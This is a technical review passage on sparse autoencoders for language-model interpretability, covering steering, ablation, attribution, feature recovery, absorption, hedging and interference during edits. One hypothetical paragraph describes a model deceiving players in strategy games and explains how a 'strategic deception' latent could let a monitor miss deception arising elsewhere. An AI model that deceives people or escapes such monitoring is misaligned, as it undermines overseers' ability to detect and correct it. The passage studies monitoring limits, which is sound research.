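A latent's effect can also change with the strength of the push. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with latents over a range of positive and negative strengths, and compared the results with those of joint and random pushes. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on phrases in which the model says that, as an AI, it has no human experience. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer.

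Turning the latent up to a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of an activation, often made the model adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher, when it should have kept the disclaimers or added more. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared completely. Only a minority of the answers at 500 were fully coherent, so some of the change may come from the model breaking down. A latent with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered against it, the model replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text remained coherent.

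They don't show that such switches are common. A search through 50 of the top-ranked latents in Qwen found no other coherent ones, because the text had usually degenerated by the time its style changed. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal length, missed much of this degeneration. Some outputs passed with only a third of the normal variety of words.

The effect can also depend on the prompt, even at ordinary strength. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) grouped latents by their effects. They took up to 64 prompts on which a latent is active, ablated it in each, and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then compared the directions of these changes. An average cosine near 1 means that ablation changes the logits in nearly the same direction each time. If the average is low,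 the effects might still lie along a few shared directions, or they might have no common pattern.

One study used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It selected some latents using tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a random word from earlier in the text. Of 239 such selections, only three had one consistent direction of effect, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. This makes sense if a latent helps with copying in general. Ablating it would lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no fixed vector of logit changes would describe its effect.

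Consistent effects were rare even among latents selected for changing a fact, in this case a city's country. Of the 10,632 that were active on enough prompts, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Effects with some low-dimensional structure were more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE. But the selection was very broad. For one SAE it included 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. Most latents in both groups fitted none of the structured categories, though the boundaries of those categories depend on chosen thresholds.

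This kind of grouping could still help researchers choose an intervention. A latent with one consistent effect is a reasonable candidate for steering with a fixed vector, but a copying latent isn't, even if its label is clear, because a useful intervention would have to change with the word to be copied.

### Choosing latents by gradient

The simplest alternative to choosing latents by activity is to choose them by predicted effect. A backward pass produces the gradient for a prompt, and multiplying that gradient by each decoder direction predicts the effect of every latent in the dictionary. This takes much less compute than the output score described earlier, which requires running the model again for each latent.

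For each task, Guo and colleagues used part of their data to pick a set of up to ten latents with the largest combined attribution. They ablated these sets on other prompts and compared the effects with those of ablating same-sized sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The attribution sets had larger effects in all 28 combinations of model and task. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating them shifted the answer's log-probability by about 2.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.03 for sets chosen by probe coefficient.

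A method that maximizes predicted ablation effects should do well in a comparison of ablation effects. The experiment also shows that the predictions carry over to new prompts. It doesn't show that these latents are better for steering towards a concept, since a latent could also have a large attribution because it disrupts the sentence in general. Attribution's advantage over FDFI was less certain. It did better in 23 of the 28 combinations, but worse on average on Gemma 2 2B.

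Attribution also becomes unreliable at high steering strengths. Guo and colleagues checked how often it identified which of the latents selected by FDFI had the strongest steering effect per unit of push. It did so in all 28 combinations when the push was one standard deviation of the latent's reading, and in 16 when the push equaled the latent's maximum strength. At five times the maximum, it succeeded in only five, little better than the three expected by chance. The Golden Gate demonstration used ten times the maximum, and finding the effect of steering that strong seems to require running the model.

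### When other components cover the loss

When latents are redundant, gradients and single ablations can both miss their effect. Suppose two latents each have strength 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either latent leaves the output at 1. The gradient for each is also zero, because a small change to a sum of 2 leaves it above the cap. Yet ablating both latents would reduce the output to 0.

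Cho and colleagues found signs of this in the Llama Scope SAEs. After ablating a latent, they ranked the tokens by applying the logit lens to the activation at the same layer. The latent's token kept roughly its old rank number, or at most doubled it, in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2. No later layer had yet had a chance to respond, so the rest of the activation must already have pointed to the token, though they describe this as the token recovering. They applied Llama Scope only to Llama-based models, so the difference might come from the models rather than the SAEs.

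Intervening on several latents together can reveal redundancy. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three latents in Qwen, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Pushing against any one of them at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but pushing against all three at once replaced its contents with placeholder text. The joint push was nearly twice as large as each single push, so they also tried random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the joint push and 6 of 2,400 with the random directions.

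They conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for writing sensible content. But their method subtracts a fixed amount along the latents' directions at every token, even where the latents are inactive. A latent for philosophy of mind, for example, is presumably inactive in most of a soup recipe. The result therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that combination of directions, but not that it needs the latents.

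Hoang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing each latent only at the strength it actually had. In one task, the model had to learn from examples in the prompt which made-up label goes with which words. Ablating nine latents of a TopK SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Such tests depend on finding the right group first, and trying every group is impractical because even 50 candidate latents can form about 2.5 billion groups of nine. Hoang and colleagues chose their nine latents because these were active on at least 90% of the task's prompts, so activity still helped them find the group.

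## Do sparse autoencoders recover the model's own features?

Choosing latents by their effects only helps if the dictionary contains latents that match the features the model uses, and nothing in an SAE's training guarantees that. The loss rewards a sparse, accurate description of the activations, and the best description depends on which texts produced them. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* gives the example of a model that never saw Wikipedia in training. An SAE trained on that model's activations for Wikipedia articles would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because the format is common there. But nothing in its training would have led the model to dedicate a direction to that format.

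In another example from the post, an SAE learns a "strategic deception" latent from a model playing Civilization and Risk. The model might instead have a broader feature for power dynamics, which happens to produce a recognizable pattern when the model deceives someone in these games. Anyone monitoring the latent would then miss deception that the broader feature caused elsewhere.

These cases are hypothetical, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents that make sense to people without finding the model's features.

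### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether SAEs recover the true features of artificial activations, where those features are known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions, so recovery was possible.

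In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well but recover very different numbers of true features.

The right directions and strengths would have explained all of the variance here, so 71% was a warning sign. For a language model, nobody knows how much variance they would explain. Features are also unusually crowded in the artificial setting. By the earlier estimate, their typical interference is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions. SAEs may therefore do better on real models.

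### Readable latents in random transformers

An SAE trained on a model with random weights would have few readable latents if such latents came only from what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They also used the models as they were before training.

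For each SAE, a language model labeled 100 latents and used the labels to judge which highlighted tokens in other passages made each latent fire. The scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, especially at larger sizes. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

The control suggests an explanation. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a word appears, and random weights don't erase that pattern. Multiplying a sum of directions by any matrix W gives another sum, with the same strengths and new directions:

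W(f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + …) = f_1 (W v_1) + f_2 (W v_2) + …

An SAE can therefore still find a latent for "papers" or "trainers", and single words are easy to label. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. This number grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. So SAEs find something in trained models that is absent from random ones, but the standard label score barely reflects it.

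### Hidden polysemanticity and redundancy

Label scores have another weakness, which is that they usually count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluation should start from what people want latents for, which is to explain a model's behavior as a sum of meaningful parts. They call a dictionary that allows this an atomic interpretable unit basis, and derive five requirements for it:

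- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Together the latents cover all the concepts.
- No latent goes unused.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

To see which latents matter most in such explanations, they measure dominance, a latent's share of the total activation strength on an input:

dominance of latent i = z_i / (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_M)

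Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents had a median combined share of 7.8%, and over 30% in some SAEs. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, an unweighted average of label scores would give those ten only 0.06% of the weight. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. An SAE can therefore seem to have one meaning per latent even though the latents that contribute most to its reconstruction are polysemantic.

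Zhang and Wang describe the dominant latents as contributing most to the model's computation, but the ablations in the previous section showed that latents with a large share of the activation strength don't necessarily have a large effect on the output. They also note that a dictionary could meet all five requirements and still be unsuitable for interventions, because that depends on how later layers use the latents.

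### Partly random dictionaries

Causal editing should be a stricter test than labeling. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions on several measures, including RAVEL, the test of swapping one fact between inputs. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, training can move the decoder directions, but each step ends by pulling back any direction whose cosine with its random starting direction has fallen below 0.8.

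The table shows results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Concept detection is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best latent, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
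| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen version matched the trained SAE on editing, and it came close on label scores (0.88 against 0.90). The frozen decoder scored little better on editing than 0.5, the score for a useless edit. At the other two layers tested, one in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so there was hardly any editing ability to match.

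Training can also turn the soft-frozen directions partway toward a feature, so they are not entirely random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can raise a latent's cosine with a feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6. *Sanity Checks* calculates that an arbitrary feature direction has essentially no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions. That rules out exact matches, but a partial match may be enough for editing, because the encoder is free to learn and the mask can combine many latents.

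The scores under tighter limits fit this reading. The editing score was 0.71 with a minimum cosine of 0.9, 0.68 with a minimum of 0.95, and 0.56 when the directions couldn't move. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so only the drop from 0.68 to 0.56 is clear.

Even so, the soft-frozen result means that a good RAVEL score doesn't show that an SAE's individual latents match the model's features. None of the soft-frozen SAE's latents can point very far from a random direction, yet it edits facts as well as an ordinary SAE. *Sanity Checks* presents this result as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general, and recommends comparing any new SAE design with all three restricted versions.

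### Different seeds, different latents

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 10% of training, one SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but its decoder directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. If directions stay close to where they start, SAEs with different random starts should learn different dictionaries.

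*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

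By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In each of nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many unshared latents had good labels. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE activated on characters inside longer, often foreign words, and their alignment was only 0.10. So a researcher who trains one SAE will probably miss some readable latents that another run would find.

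Still, 42% is far more than chance would produce. A random direction in 768 dimensions would rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with any of 32,768 others. The shared fraction fell with more latents or more active latents and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported over 90%.

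The latents that fail to reappear may also matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new training run, across several models, layers and SAE designs. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In artificial data, SAEs could recover the right low-dimensional subspace but divide it among their latents differently in each run, so the latents would look unrelated even though the SAEs had found the same subspace.

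Stability alone doesn't show that the model uses a latent, because two SAEs trained on the same texts should also agree on any strong pattern that comes from the texts.

### No final list at any size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE finds canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (they don't break down into smaller ones).

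To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 small SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. The 657 latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. One of them represented the phrase "make sure". The remaining latents tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding them counted it twice. They found both kinds at each doubling up to 12,288 latents.

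To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. The entries for the Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

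The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained part may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Related features also tend to have overlapping directions, so a model could have a separate Einstein feature whose direction partly resembles the one for scientists. We can't tell from breaking down the direction whether the model computes with a separate Einstein feature or with a combination of more general ones.

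### Structure in the reconstruction error

At every size tested, some of the activation remains in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that this error is not just noise. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

e ≈ Bx

The best such matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

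Suppose an SAE reconstructs the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional activation exactly but has no latent for the third. Its error is (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map can predict perfectly from the activation. The linearly predictable part of an SAE's error may thus contain directions that the dictionary has missed. This fits the finding that the predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow.

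The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were harder to label. The researchers suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered linear features, in which case larger SAEs of the same kind might never capture it.

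Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The error can therefore carry effects that no latent captures. An ablation that adds the error back keeps those effects, which could explain some failed ablations. Engels and colleagues measured overall text prediction, so their results don't show how much of any particular concept the error holds. It may hold little about the facts in RAVEL, since adding it back barely changed SAEBench's scores.

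### The case for atomic features

Unstable latents don't rule out a fixed set of underlying features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much of the variation is expected when SAEs are too small to hold every feature. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of M features, with directions distinct enough that the sum determines each feature's strength.

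They prove that this dictionary is the only efficient one if the features occur in all combinations and their strengths vary enough. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with a lower maximum number of active entries, and any smaller dictionary needs a maximum at least twice as high. They call the features in this dictionary atoms.

The theorem depends on how freely feature strengths vary in real models, which is hard to check without already knowing the features. Smith's colored shapes seem to contradict the theorem, because nine latents such as "red triangle" can replace the six color and shape features with only one latent active at a time. This works because color and shape have a fixed strength of 1 in that example. If the strengths of "red" and "triangle" varied independently, no single direction would fit every red triangle.

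Their second result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. If no atom almost always brings another with it, a well-trained SAE with m latents and the right sparsity recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. This guarantee is weak. Suppose the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i². T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers only about the first √(m/C) atoms. Even with C = 1, that is 362 atoms for an SAE with 131,072 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

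Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one. In the smallest SAEs, which have 4,096 latents, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs.

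Second, SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of datasets. Overlap between some of the datasets can't alone explain this, because principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in 1%.

The third and most surprising prediction is that when a general latent splits into specific ones as SAEs grow, the general latent will return at still larger sizes. One example is the Gemini latent for words starting with "a". In the SAE with 512 latents, it fired on 88% to 100% of words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, it still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24% to 39% of words in the other three groups, which had latents of their own. At 131,072 latents, it again fired on 93% to 100% of the words in each group.

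Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for latents that combine several atoms. A medium-sized SAE saves space by merging "starts with a" and "starts with ab" into one latent, while a large one can give each its own. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. This may answer Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs averaged only 35 to 44 active latents at every size.

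The results also conflict less with the seed experiments than they seem to. The 70% figure comes from fairly small SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller SAEs. In both studies, latents that fired often were generally more likely to have matches, as the recovery principle predicts.

None of this fully answers the worry that SAEs describe the data rather than the model's own features. Different collections of text share many topics, so SAEs could agree across datasets without finding the model's own variables. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of a latent in the Nemotron SAE. This may be because the two models learned the same features or because the two SAEs found the same patterns in the texts.

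Peng and colleagues checked whether latents reappear and whether they fire on the right texts, but not whether changing them has the expected effect. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer computes with it. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream of language models as a natural place to test the theory next.

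## How do nested, correlated and overlapping features spoil an intervention?

An SAE can find roughly the right directions and still have latents that are hard to edit with. A latent may fail to activate when its feature is present, or its direction may include part of another feature. Even a latent without these faults can disturb other features when its direction overlaps with theirs. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these problems but have mostly tested them without checking what the language model then writes.

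### Absorption

The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE could represent it by activating two latents, one for the letter and one for the word. It could also give the "short" latent a decoder direction that combines both, and keep the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word, which is called absorption. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, but absorption needs one active latent instead of two and lowers the L1 penalty, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier red triangle example.

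Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", a latent that fires on variants of that word had by far the largest ablation effect. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the letter's direction. Ablating it had no effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it, so the model had been relying on the letter information in the "short" latent.

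Ablating the "starts with S" latent has no effect on the word "short", because that latent is already zero there. Ablating the "short" latent removes the first-letter information along with everything else that latent carries. Absorption could spoil a swap of city facts in the same way. Suppose the "Paris" latent has absorbed "in France" and the "Tokyo" latent has absorbed "in Japan". Copying only the country latents from Tokyo to Paris then changes nothing, because they are inactive on both cities. Copying the city latents changes the language as well as the country.

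Splitting is a milder problem than absorption. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A researcher who finds both can edit the whole feature. An absorbed feature is harder to edit because the general latent looks complete, but the cases it misses are scattered over latents with unrelated labels.

To measure absorption, they looked for words whose first letter a probe identified correctly but where none of the main latents for that letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a clearly larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser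 SAEs. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses words where several latents together represent the letter or a main latent still fires weakly. The method also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to a later token.

### Nested dictionaries as a repair

Matryoshka SAEs, the nested design that did best on RAVEL in SAEBench, were built to prevent absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents, in which the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents also had to work as complete dictionaries. Apart from a small extra term, the loss adds up the squared errors of all five:

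loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the dictionary sizes m

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent does not activate on the word "short", the smallest dictionary cannot represent the word's first letter. Error then rises in that dictionary and in every other one that lacks the "short" latent. Absorption now adds error, which can outweigh the benefit of using one fewer latent.

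On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

These absorption scores are correlational, although the original measure was causal. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench, in which Karvonen and colleagues had dropped the ablation step so that the score would work in every layer. The SAEBench version measures how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 shows that the letter latents are more complete, but not that changing them has a better effect on the model.

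Matryoshka SAEs also did best on two SAEBench tests that involve ablation:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender go together. Researchers ablate a few latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

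In both tests, the classifier takes the SAE's output directly, and the language model never processes the edited activation. The tests therefore show whether an edit removes the right information, but not how the edit affects the model's behavior. RAVEL does run the model on the edited activation, so Matryoshka SAEs' first place on RAVEL is the best causal evidence for them.

Less absorption probably doesn't explain the RAVEL result. The C²R training penalty, described earlier, also reduced absorption but left the RAVEL score about the same. However, the absorption score measures absorption only for first-letter features, so it may not reliably show whether city latents have absorbed country features.

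The benefits of nesting also depend on the size of the dictionary and the model. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. This fits the finding by Leask and colleagues that latents in large SAEs often break down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. On the much smaller model Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs showed no SCR advantage. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

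### Hedging

Absorption needs a dictionary large enough to hold both features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that if there is room for only one and the two are correlated, the SAE instead mixes some of the missing feature into the other feature's latent.

One of their examples has a single latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1, "dog" with direction (1, 0) and "corgi" with direction (0, 1). "Dog" is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with "corgi" on 10%, and "corgi" never occurs without "dog". A latent that points exactly along "dog" has an average squared error of 0.10, all of it from leaving out "corgi". The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when the latent points along (0.96, 0.29), because the SAE then reconstructs corgis much better and other dogs only a little worse.

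Steering with this latent and ablating it both cause errors. Steering 10 units along it adds 9.6 units of "dog" but also 2.9 of "corgi". Ablating it on an ordinary dog changes the activation from (1, 0) to about (0.08, −0.28), which pushes the model away from "corgi" even though that feature was absent.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't solve this, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it includes some "corgi". The mixing comes from reducing reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the missing one, so steering towards the first would suppress the second. If they are independent, the latent includes none of the missing feature, although the SAE's offset still includes some.

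To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They shifted more along these directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536. In one case, the new latent represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that shifted most along its direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used to link to them.

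However, random directions are a weak control because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The new latents and the changes in the old ones probably both tend to point along the same high-variance directions, so some of the measured effect might occur even without hedging.

### Why the repair for absorption increases hedging

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off, because their inner dictionaries are small SAEs, and hedging is worst in small SAEs. The first latents have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so mixing in parts of features that the inner dictionary has no latents for lowers their error.

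Chanin and colleagues proposed giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. When features form a hierarchy, hedging makes the general latent fire more strongly when the specific feature is present, and absorption makes it fire less, so the right weights could make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. In real models, the best balance may differ between features.

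Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Weighting each dictionary at about 0.75 times the next larger one, down to 0.32 for the smallest, beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP and on detecting concepts with a few latents. SCR scores were higher with heavier weights on the smaller dictionaries, and the researchers couldn't explain why SCR and TPP disagreed when both are meant to measure the same thing. None of these scores depends on the text the model generates. The researchers suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs trail supervised methods, but better TPP scores don't establish that.

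The cancellation argument is also weaker for steering than for detection. It concerns when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, whereas steering uses the decoder direction. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's decoder direction, but absorption leaves that direction unchanged, so absorption does not cancel the error from hedging.

### Interference during an edit

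Even if every latent stood for exactly one feature, changing one could affect others whose directions overlap with it. Adding α units along the unit direction d_i changes the reading along another unit direction d_j as follows:

d_j · (x + α d_i) = d_j · x + α (d_i · d_j)

When two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first raises the projection onto the second by 3. If each feature usually has a strength of about 10 when present, the model may respond as if the second were weakly present.

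No large dictionary can avoid overlap entirely. For N unit directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the squared cosines between one direction and all the others add up to at least N/d − 1 on average. With 65,536 latents and 2,304 dimensions, that is about 27. If the overlap is spread evenly, a push of 10 along one direction changes each of the other readings by about 0.2, roughly the same as with random directions. A training penalty can remove the large overlaps between particular latents, but it can't reduce the overall overlap much below that level.

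Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved in *Superposition Without Interference?* that these squared cosines limit the error an edit causes in the output probabilities, assuming the model reads each feature along the same direction that represents it. If the model reads features along other directions, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier, two features can overlap heavily without disturbing each other.

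They tested the idea by changing both the SAE and the language model. They started with an SAE of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and continued training it on math problems, adding a penalty on the squared dot products between its decoder directions. They then froze the decoder, placed the SAE after layer 13 so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model to work with it.

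For the main test, the researchers found 12 latents for male first names and took 30 word problems about a man or boy. In each problem, they switched off the latent for his name wherever it appeared and set another name's latent to a strength of 200. Ideally, the model would then solve the same problem using the new name. In one extra example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer of 624.

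The table compares the SAE without a penalty to the one with the strictest penalty. Text overlap is the share of the unedited answer that reappears in the same order in the edited answer. Latent shift measures how much the mix of active latents changes, so lower is better.

| Concept swapped | New word appears | Text overlap | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
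| Animals | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Locations | – | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

The improvement from 62.2% to 74.9% is in a causal score, since it measures what the model writes after an edit. Accuracy on the math problems didn't differ significantly. Name swaps also worked more often with stricter penalties in a second model, Llama 3.2 1B.

The evidence that edits became more isolated is weaker. For names, text overlap and latent shift barely improved under the strictest penalty, and both were worse under the two milder penalties than with no penalty. Accuracy is also an easy test of isolation, because the answer to a word problem doesn't depend on anyone's name, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

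The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The strictest penalty left only about two-thirds as many latents in use, which alone would reduce crowding. The error bars reflect variation between examples, not between training runs, and there was only one SAE per penalty. Most importantly, the language model had adapted to the SAE. The study suggests that a model can learn to work with nearly perpendicular directions, but not that the penalty finds better latents for an unmodified model.

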